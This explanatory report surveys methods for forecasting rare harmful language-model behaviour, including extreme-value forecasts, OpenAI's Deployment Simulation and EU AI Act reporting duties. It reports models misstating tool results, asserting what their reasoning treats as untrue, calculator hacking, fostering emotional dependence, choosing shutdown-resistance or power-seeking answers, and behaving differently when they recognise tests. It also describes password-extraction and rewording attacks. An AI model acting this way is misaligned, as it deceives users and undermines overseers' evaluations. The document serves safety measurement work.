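To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The riskiest of n queries will usually be somewhere near it. Probabilities can't go above 1, so a straight line through them would eventually give impossible forecasts. The researchers therefore convert each probability into a score that has no upper or lower limit and rises with p:

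score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones. The method assumes that the highest scores follow a straight line of the form

log(share of queries above a score) = a · score + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. The share of queries above Q is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) equals −log n, this gives

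Q = −(log n + b) / a

and converting the score back into a probability gives

p = e^(−e^(−Q))

The paper has log n − b instead of log n + b, which must be a typo, as the example below confirms. The researchers find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Because the line is straight, the score rises by the same amount each time n grows tenfold, so −log p shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the top one-in-100 query has a p of 0.01%, or 10⁻⁴, and the top one-in-1,000 query has a p of 0.1%, or 10⁻³. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 again for each further tenfold increase in n.

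| Number of queries (n) | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the top one-in-n query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Here a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. With the sign as printed in the paper, the formula would give a probability of 97% for the one-in-100 query, but the measured probability is 0.01%.

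Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, makes a straight line plausible. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions, much as the average of many draws tends towards a bell curve. In one of these, the Gumbel family, each equal step up in score makes higher scores rarer by the same factor, such as ten, so their frequency falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

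The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the training of language models, where errors decrease along a fairly regular curve as developers use more computing power. Picking the riskiest of n queries is also a kind of search, and a larger n means more searching. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

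### Anthropic's experiments

The main experiments, on misuse, used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind both. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model, whereas estimating p from replies may take thousands. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results on separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which stood in for real use.

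The baseline is a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores. Its forecasts depend mostly on ordinary queries, while the Gumbel method uses only the riskiest. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| | Gumbel method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Error in worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
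| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Error in behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72% of worst-query forecasts were that close. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of these misses may not matter, because a developer would treat a risk of one in a billion much like one in a trillion. The average error was under two percentage points when measured as a plain difference between probabilities.

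The Gumbel method tends to forecast too high, which is safer than forecasting too low. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace this tendency partly to how the method places the test scores on the line. It treats the highest score in a test of 1,000 as a one-in-1,000 score, but the true rarity of that score varies from test to test and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. As a result, the line tends to rise too steeply.

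A model can give the same harmful instructions in many different words, so any particular harmful sentence is only a stand-in for harmful help. In a smaller experiment, the researchers drew at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a revealing keyword anywhere in each reply. Forecasts for the worst query were off by only 0.17 powers of ten on average. When no test query produced the keyword more than half the time but some later query did, 75% of the forecasts predicted this. These results are better than the main ones partly because the probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

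In another experiment, which involved no attackers, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts that told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as an assistant in sales, medicine, law and other fields. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When they combined ten questions into one measure, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that a model's choice between two given answers may not match its behaviour in an open-ended task.

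The forecasts can also help testers who deliberately search for failures decide whether to spend their budget on many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by an expensive one. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 such comparisons, hardly more than the 54% from always choosing the same model. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

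### From thousands of queries to billions

The largest query set in the worst-query experiments had 90,000 queries, while ChatGPT handles billions of prompts a day. The gap is smaller than it looks, because every misuse query in the experiments was an attempt to get dangerous information. If one ChatGPT prompt in 100,000 were such an attempt, 90,000 attempts would correspond to nine billion prompts, or less than four days of traffic at 2.5 billion a day. A developer using the method therefore has to know both how common such attempts are and how often they succeed.

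Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at larger scales, where checking it directly would be impractical. But small errors at the start of the line grow as it is extended. In the example above, if the one-in-1,000 query had a measured p of 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 5.9% instead of 2.1%. A measured p of 0.05% would give a forecast of 0.6%. With only ten points on the line, one unusual query can change the forecast a lot. The average error in worst-query forecasts fell from 2.0 to 1.3 powers of ten as the test grew from 100 queries to 1,000.

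### Kinds of query that the test lacks

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict the temperature further down. The comparison also illustrates a danger, because in many lakes in summer the water turns sharply colder at a certain depth, and this drop can't be predicted from measurements above it.

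The equivalent for a chatbot is a rare kind of query with much higher risk. OpenAI estimated that signs of suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05% of messages. At that rate, a random test of 1,000 messages will probably contain none, while 90,000 messages would contain about 45. If the test contains none, the line describes only the other messages, and the forecast can be far too low even though the test and later use have the same distribution.

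Schwarzer and Niekum found that their forecasts were too low on real prompts. They used messages labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For eleven models, they forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. At each model's worst deployment size, the true risk was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models did not have consistently smaller errors.

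These tests were harsher than Anthropic's. Each forecast used only 44 test prompts, and the factors come from the size at which each model's forecast was least accurate. In larger tests of one small model, forecasts of a similar risk were on average too low when based on 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The results show that the method can overestimate or underestimate the risk on real prompts, but not that it usually underestimates it.

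A statistical method called the Good-Turing estimate can help testers judge how much they have missed. If 20 of 1,000 test sessions each showed a behaviour that appeared in no other session, the chance that the next session shows something new is about 2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid even if testers keep checking it and stop once it is low enough. In an experiment with a target of 95%, the bound held throughout the first 10,000 samples in about 96% of runs. A developer could use such a bound to see that a test is too small, but not to judge how dangerous the missing behaviours are.

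### Shifting inputs and persistent users

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Schwarzer and Niekum did, using a password game in which a model is told never to reveal a secret password and each query tries to extract it. They chose a deliberately severe shift, with only the mildest kind of attack in the test and the other kinds in later use. The average squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The typical error roughly doubled on a logarithmic scale, which would turn a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 into one that is off by a factor of 2,500.

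The method also assumes that users' queries don't depend on the model's earlier replies. But real attackers try again, change their wording and, as with Grok, copy what worked for others. A query with a p of 1%, sent a hundred times, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models repeated attempts, with an unknown success rate for each query.

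Rewording can matter even more than repetition. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to defeat any safeguard. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the riskiest rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply from about one in eight million to 28%. Someone who rephrases a question until it works will soon move from typical queries to the riskiest ones. An attacker's hundred attempts may therefore carry as much risk as a far larger number of random queries, and the forecast failure would occur earlier than the number of queries suggests.

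### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecast depends on accurate elicitation probabilities for the riskiest test queries. These can be estimated by sampling many replies and counting the harmful ones, but if the probability is one in 100,000, it takes about 100,000 replies to find a single harmful one. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by measuring the probability that the model produces a fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any reply that a judge, in their case another language model, classifies as harmful.

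They use importance sampling, which draws replies from a version of the model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. To create this version, they change the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. For each reply x, they calculate

w(x) = P_original(x) / P_unsafe(x)

where P is the probability that each version gives exactly that reply. The estimate of p is the average of w(x) over all the replies drawn, with harmless replies counted as zero. Suppose half the replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times as likely there as in the original. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 0.01%. A direct sample of 500 replies would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful reply at all, whereas 500 replies from the unsafe version would contain about 250.

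In the experiments, the method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internal parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial chatbots. The judge can also make mistakes. The experiments covered only single replies, and ChatGPT's safeguards have been less reliable in long conversations.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict worst-query risk, treating 30% of 7,725 reworded requests as the test and the rest as later use. The predictions were close, but the later set was only a little over twice the size of the test. Because the split was random, rewordings of the same request were probably in both parts. The German mine experiment had the same weakness, with nearly identical recordings in both training and testing. Angell and colleagues' result is therefore much weaker evidence about new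 users than Anthropic's forecasts, which extrapolated by a factor of 100.

Other methods break a rare event into less rare steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method defines intermediate levels, estimates the chance of getting from each level to the next, and multiplies these chances. If there are six levels and one attempt in ten passes each, the overall probability is one in a million, and the tester can estimate it without waiting for a one-in-a-million event.

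*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works step by step, but needs neither an unsafe version of the model nor extra training. It periodically shifts its sampling budget towards half-finished replies whose internal signals suggest that harm is more likely. If those signals are poor guides to harm, the method can use much of its budget on harmless replies.

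All these approaches look for actual failures, which Schwarzer and Niekum point out can be dangerous when the system being tested can act in the world. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier approach that avoids looking for failures. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often activity drawn from that distribution would produce the unwanted output. This could work even when nobody can find an input that causes the failure, but only if the fitted distribution is accurate far from the data.

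### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a collection of queries into a small test set and a large set that represents later use. They forecast the highest risk in the large set from the small one and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60.

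A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method therefore keeps only adjustments that would lower a query's risk.

Training on a risk score can make the score less informative, as happened with OpenAI's A/B test after the company trained ChatGPT on users' ratings. The score in the password game covers only the first word or part of a word in the reply, so a model could learn to reveal the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a mid-sized model. The original version revealed the password in 388 replies, and the trained version revealed it in none.

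Results on real prompts were less impressive. In the first attempt on toxic WildChat messages, the forecasts improved but the models stopped giving usable answers, and most of the replies the researchers checked were largely asterisks. A gentler version kept the models working normally and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The researchers trained and tested both versions on the same kinds of query, so there is no evidence yet that the forecasts would improve for other kinds.

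## Replaying past conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

Forecasts from small tests become less reliable when later queries differ from the test queries, so a developer needs realistic test queries. It can take them from people who already use its product. In June 2026 OpenAI published such a method, called Deployment Simulation, which replays people's conversations with an older model and lets an unreleased model write the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on four releases of ChatGPT models. The researchers all work at OpenAI, so the company was assessing its own method on its own models.

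### How a replay works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI draws a random sample of messages that users sent to GPT-5.2. It cuts off each conversation after the sampled message and has GPT-5.4 write the next reply. The user may have left out important details or misunderstood an earlier reply, and GPT-5.4 has to cope with that just as it would after release.

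An automated audit then searches GPT-5.4's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list and writes fixed instructions for a grader, another model that checks whether a reply shows a given misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After the release, OpenAI uses the same grader and instructions on people's real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compares the results.

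If X is the new model, Y is the old one and c is a kind of misbehaviour, the method assumes that

r_c(X) ≈ r_c(X → Y)

where r_c(X) is the share of X's replies in real use that show c, and r_c(X → Y) is the share when X continues conversations that people had with Y. This holds if the simulated ChatGPT works like the real one and people write to X much as they wrote to Y.

### What OpenAI measured

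The study covers about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve forbidden content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

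The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the final forecasts were still blind, although people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing the forecasts with, and correcting these made Deployment Simulation look worse.

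The researchers compared replaying past conversations with two simpler methods. One checks whether a new model does better than the old one on the "challenging prompts" from OpenAI's regular safety tests. These prompts are past conversations in which ChatGPT misbehaved, and they cover nine of the 11 kinds of forbidden content. The other assumes each misbehaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model.

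### Which faults became more common

Comparing the rates of nine kinds of forbidden content across three changes of model gives 27 changes in rate. In 13 of them, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted seven (54%). These percentages appear in press accounts such as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

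Extremist content accounts for three of the six changes that the challenging prompts missed. No model produced extremist content on those prompts, so the results showed no change in either direction. Deployment Simulation got all three right, but luck probably helped, because its forecasts were based on simulated rates of about one or two per 100,000 replies. In a sample of 200,000 conversations, that would mean one to three flagged replies. Without extremist content, Deployment Simulation got nine of the ten remaining changes right, and the challenging prompts got seven.

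Among the larger changes, Deployment Simulation got the direction wrong only for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell but the real one rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. For the 14 smaller changes, it was right eight times and forecasts based on the challenging prompts were right nine times, both hardly better than guessing. Small changes matter less, but the evidence for the method's main success consists of only 13 cases, and just four of them come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts.

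### How common each fault became

Predicting the actual rate of a behaviour is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

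| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
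| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model does sums with its web browser tool while acting as if it were searching for information. The forecast rate of this behaviour was 21 times too low. The error on emotional dependence was smaller but probably more serious, given the harm that can come to ChatGPT's most vulnerable users. The real rate rose two and a half times, while the forecast suggested a slight fall.

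The researchers had predicted that their method would beat the assumption that nothing changes. To test this, they scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome:

loss = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number that the grader flagged. A lower loss is better. Deployment Simulation had a lower loss than the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, far from the usual threshold of 0.05. Common misbehaviours weigh heavily in this score, so the excellent forecast for tool results and the poor one for false statements almost cancelled out.

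The median error leads to the same conclusion. Calculated from the paper's list of rates for GPT-5.4, it is about 1.5 for both Deployment Simulation and the old rates.

Williams and colleagues point out that their method had a smaller error than the old rates for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Dividing the cases this way biases the comparison against the old rates, which are by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group. OpenAI also can't know before a release which misbehaviours will change that much. It could use the old rates as a starting point and treat a large simulated change as a reason to investigate.

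Deployment Simulation predicted real rates better than the challenging prompts did, with a lower loss for six of nine kinds of forbidden content and a p-value of 0.047. The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. In the forecasts made before the release, Deployment Simulation did better for seven of the nine kinds, with a p-value of 0.13. The challenging prompts were also a fairly weak baseline. To convert test scores into real rates, the researchers fitted a separate line for each kind of content, using only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a real rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

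### A faulty simulation or different users

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated ChatGPT differs from the real one, or because people write different things to the new model. To separate these errors, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued its own users' conversations. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and R the real rate. Then

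R / F = (R / S) · (S / F)

S and R come from the same users' conversations and the same model, so apart from chance, any difference between them comes from the simulation. F and S come from the same model in the same simulation, so the difference between them measures the effect of the change in conversations. The two errors can also cancel out. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast matches the real rate by accident.

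The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For calculator hacking, the simulation alone therefore made the rate at least eight times too low.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the real ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search in a simulation may return different results from the original search or fail in a different way.

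It is encouraging that the change in conversations mattered so little, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users write. But the conditions were favourable, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product and the conversations were only a few months apart. The researchers also measured the real rates between 7 and 21 days after the release, when users may have only begun to adapt. OpenAI's study of new accounts found that people's habits were still changing after months.

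Rates also vary while a model is in use. The rate of the typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Users may not be the cause, because OpenAI adjusts its system prompts during that time. Whatever the cause, the researchers now think it would have been better to replay only the most recent conversations.

### Finding a fault that nobody was looking for

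Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, when OpenAI had no test for it. The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem in advance. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, which had failed to catch ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. But it is only one success, the fault was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

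The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the researchers conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion assumes that the audit always notices a fault that appears ten times, which a single retrospective success only weakly supports.

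### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This is a problem for safety tests because a model may behave better when it expects someone to check its answers. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its developers intend.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how others are overseeing or grading it.

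| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Conventional tests were easy to recognise from features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that looked like tests often came from people trying out ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork. The researchers also had a model rate, from 0 to 100, how far metagaming had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions. The average was below 0.1 for real and replayed conversations but over 50 for the two groups of alignment tests.

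Replayed conversations produced even fewer signs that the model was aware of being tested than real ones did. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a commenter suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that the simulation contained fewer of them. If so, the low figure is partly another result of an imperfect simulation.

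The experiment also replayed only GPT-5.2's own conversations. In a forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might detect that they don't read like its own. This may not harm the forecast much, since ChatGPT also moves existing conversations to a new model after a real release.

### Long conversations, missing users and rare faults

Each simulation covers only one new reply. Suppose a man told GPT-5.2 that his neighbours were poisoning him, and GPT-5.2 gently disagreed. The replayed conversation includes that disagreement, even if the new model would have encouraged him from the start. OpenAI can see how the new model answers his latest message, but not what he would have believed after talking to it for an hour. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This result concerns average rates and may not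 hold for long conversations, in which ChatGPT's safeguards have been less reliable.

OpenAI excluded from the sample users who had not allowed it to use their data to improve its models, along with temporary chats, conversations with attached files, company accounts, the coding tool Codex and use through the API. Some of these gaps could matter for safety. A person may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, and someone who wants advice on a medical report will probably attach it.

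OpenAI does not expect the method to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault just below that rate would still occur thousands of times a day across ChatGPT. The researchers suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, as in the methods for estimating rare failures. Oversampling would not help with a danger that only a new feature creates.

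The forecasts also depend on the grader. The same grader is used for both the forecast and the outcome, so its mistakes can cancel out when the two are compared. If it misses half of the bad replies in both, the forecast can match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. False alarms also matter when misbehaviour is rare. The grader flagged 3.7 of every 100,000 real GPT-5.4 replies as unsafe on self-harm. If it wrongly flags two harmless replies in every 100,000, more than half of those flags are mistakes.

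This kind of mistake has occurred in OpenAI's tests. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI traced one poor score to users who had asked for translations of text with forbidden content. OpenAI's rules allow such translations.

For most kinds of dishonesty, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning. The grader can tell that a model said something it had treated as untrue only if the reasoning shows this. Future models may reason less clearly or hide their intentions. OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

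### When a new model changes what people ask

Replaying old conversations cannot show how people will respond to a model they have never used. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue that conversation history alone cannot identify the process behind users' future messages. Their argument applies to OpenAI's replay method, although they do not discuss it.

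Suppose people ask GPT-5.2 only for short pieces of code. They may need nothing longer, or they may have learned that it fails at long programs, and the old conversations look the same in either case. If short pieces are all they need, they will send the same requests to its successor. But if they were working around a weakness, they will soon ask a better model for whole programs, and it may fail in ways that short requests never revealed.

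Mukundan and colleagues give a general reason why more data of the same kind would not settle such a question. Let o stand for everything in the records and z for something they don't contain, such as users' reasons. Any assumption q(z | o) about how the reasons relate to the records gives a complete description

p(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

and all these descriptions fit the records equally well, because they share the same p(o). To choose between them, a developer needs another kind of evidence. OpenAI could ask users why they keep their requests short, or give the new model to a small random group and watch what they do with it.

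The second simulation for GPT-5.4 provides some evidence of this other kind, because it used conversations in which people had already begun to adapt. The effect was small for that release. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming it would also be small after a large change in what a model can do. They list new tools, world events and seasonal habits as other reasons conversations may change.

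People can also change each other's behaviour. Replaying earlier requests to Grok might have shown that it would undress people in photographs, but not that the number of images would rise fourteenfold within days.

A developer can at least prepare for changes in the mix of familiar requests, in line with Mukundan and colleagues' advice to examine several plausible environments. For example, if misbehaviour is ten times as common when the model uses tools, raising the share of replies that use them from 10% to 30% would nearly double the overall rate. This calculation takes almost no extra work once the grader has labelled the replies, but it can't include a use that nobody has tried yet.

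### Coding agents and imitation tools

Realistic simulation is much harder for coding agents. An agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. OpenAI can rarely reconstruct everything the agent had access to, and letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

The researchers therefore had another model imitate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the imitator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. It can consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The original session helps most when the new agent works much like the old one, because the imitator can then reuse real responses, including error messages.

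To test the imitation, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was also the imitator, so a different judge might notice flaws that it overlooks. Better evidence is that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with imitation tools, its misbehaviour rates roughly matched those in real use.

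OpenAI used about 120,000 sessions with GPT-5.4 to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave, and predicted that it would misbehave more often in most categories. The paper does not compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The sessions came from OpenAI employees, who know far more about these systems than most users do. They are suited to predicting risks inside the company, but they provide little evidence about what happens when someone with no programming experience lets an agent work freely on her files.

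OpenAI has continued to use the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor, so some of the drop could be due to the monitor missing more problems.

### What outsiders can test with WildChat

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations. Outside auditors could instead use WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT's models and agreed to have their messages published.

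Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often each model would misbehave. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given misbehaviour, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good given that the conversations were two to three years old and often very short.

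*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports further results with five models. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in the rate. The replays also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate. But errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviours involving tools and long tasks, which rarely occur in WildChat.

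Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning, but they can still learn a good deal from its replies alone. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar faults rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, although the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also appear in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated test with invented scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as making things up. A less cautious explanation is that ordinary conversations also reveal something about the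 rare and serious dangers that Petri is designed to find. Sheahan and Carroll also admit that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check does not rule out that bias.

A developer could train its models on WildChat, deliberately or not, which would make them look safer in a test that replays WildChat conversations than they are in use. Auditors would struggle to notice, because they can't compare their forecasts with the rates in real use.

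For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can fully check the results for GPT-5.4, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since June. Another company with a popular chatbot could repeat the study on its own conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing both the forecasts and the later results in system cards. Outsiders could then see how often the forecasts were right, though they would still have to trust the company's measurements.

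## Legal duties to watch AI systems after release

OpenAI voluntarily compared its forecasts with later use and published the results. The European Union's AI Act will require some companies to collect evidence after release and report serious harm to a public authority, but only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The EU has postponed most of the rules for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028.

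### Which systems count as high-risk

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and ranking emergency calls. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a lift or a medical device that needs an independent check under other EU law.

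An ordinary chatbot fits neither description, so the incident rules for high-risk systems would not have applied to the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, no matter how many distressed users it affected. Robotaxis are also outside these rules, because under the Act cars fall under vehicle law, which has its own recall process. A sepsis alert would probably count as a medical device, so its provider would report harm to patients under the EU's medical device rules and use the AI Act's procedure only for violations of fundamental rights.

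### What providers and deployers must do

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means that providers must systematically collect and review evidence on a product after it is sold or put into use. They must write a plan and gather data on the system's performance throughout its life, from deployers or other sources, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 72 does not prescribe a method, a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so a provider could use the kind of statistical alarm that researchers have developed for hospital models.

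Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a likely link between the system and the harm. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also sets final deadlines, counted from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

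| Kind of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act does not require providers of high-risk AI systems to report near misses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives a significant drop in accuracy as an example of a malfunction, but a provider has to report it only if serious harm follows. Waymo recalled its cars for passing school buses although it knew of no collisions. If a high-risk system in the EU made an equally dangerous mistake and nobody was hurt, Article 73 would not require a report.

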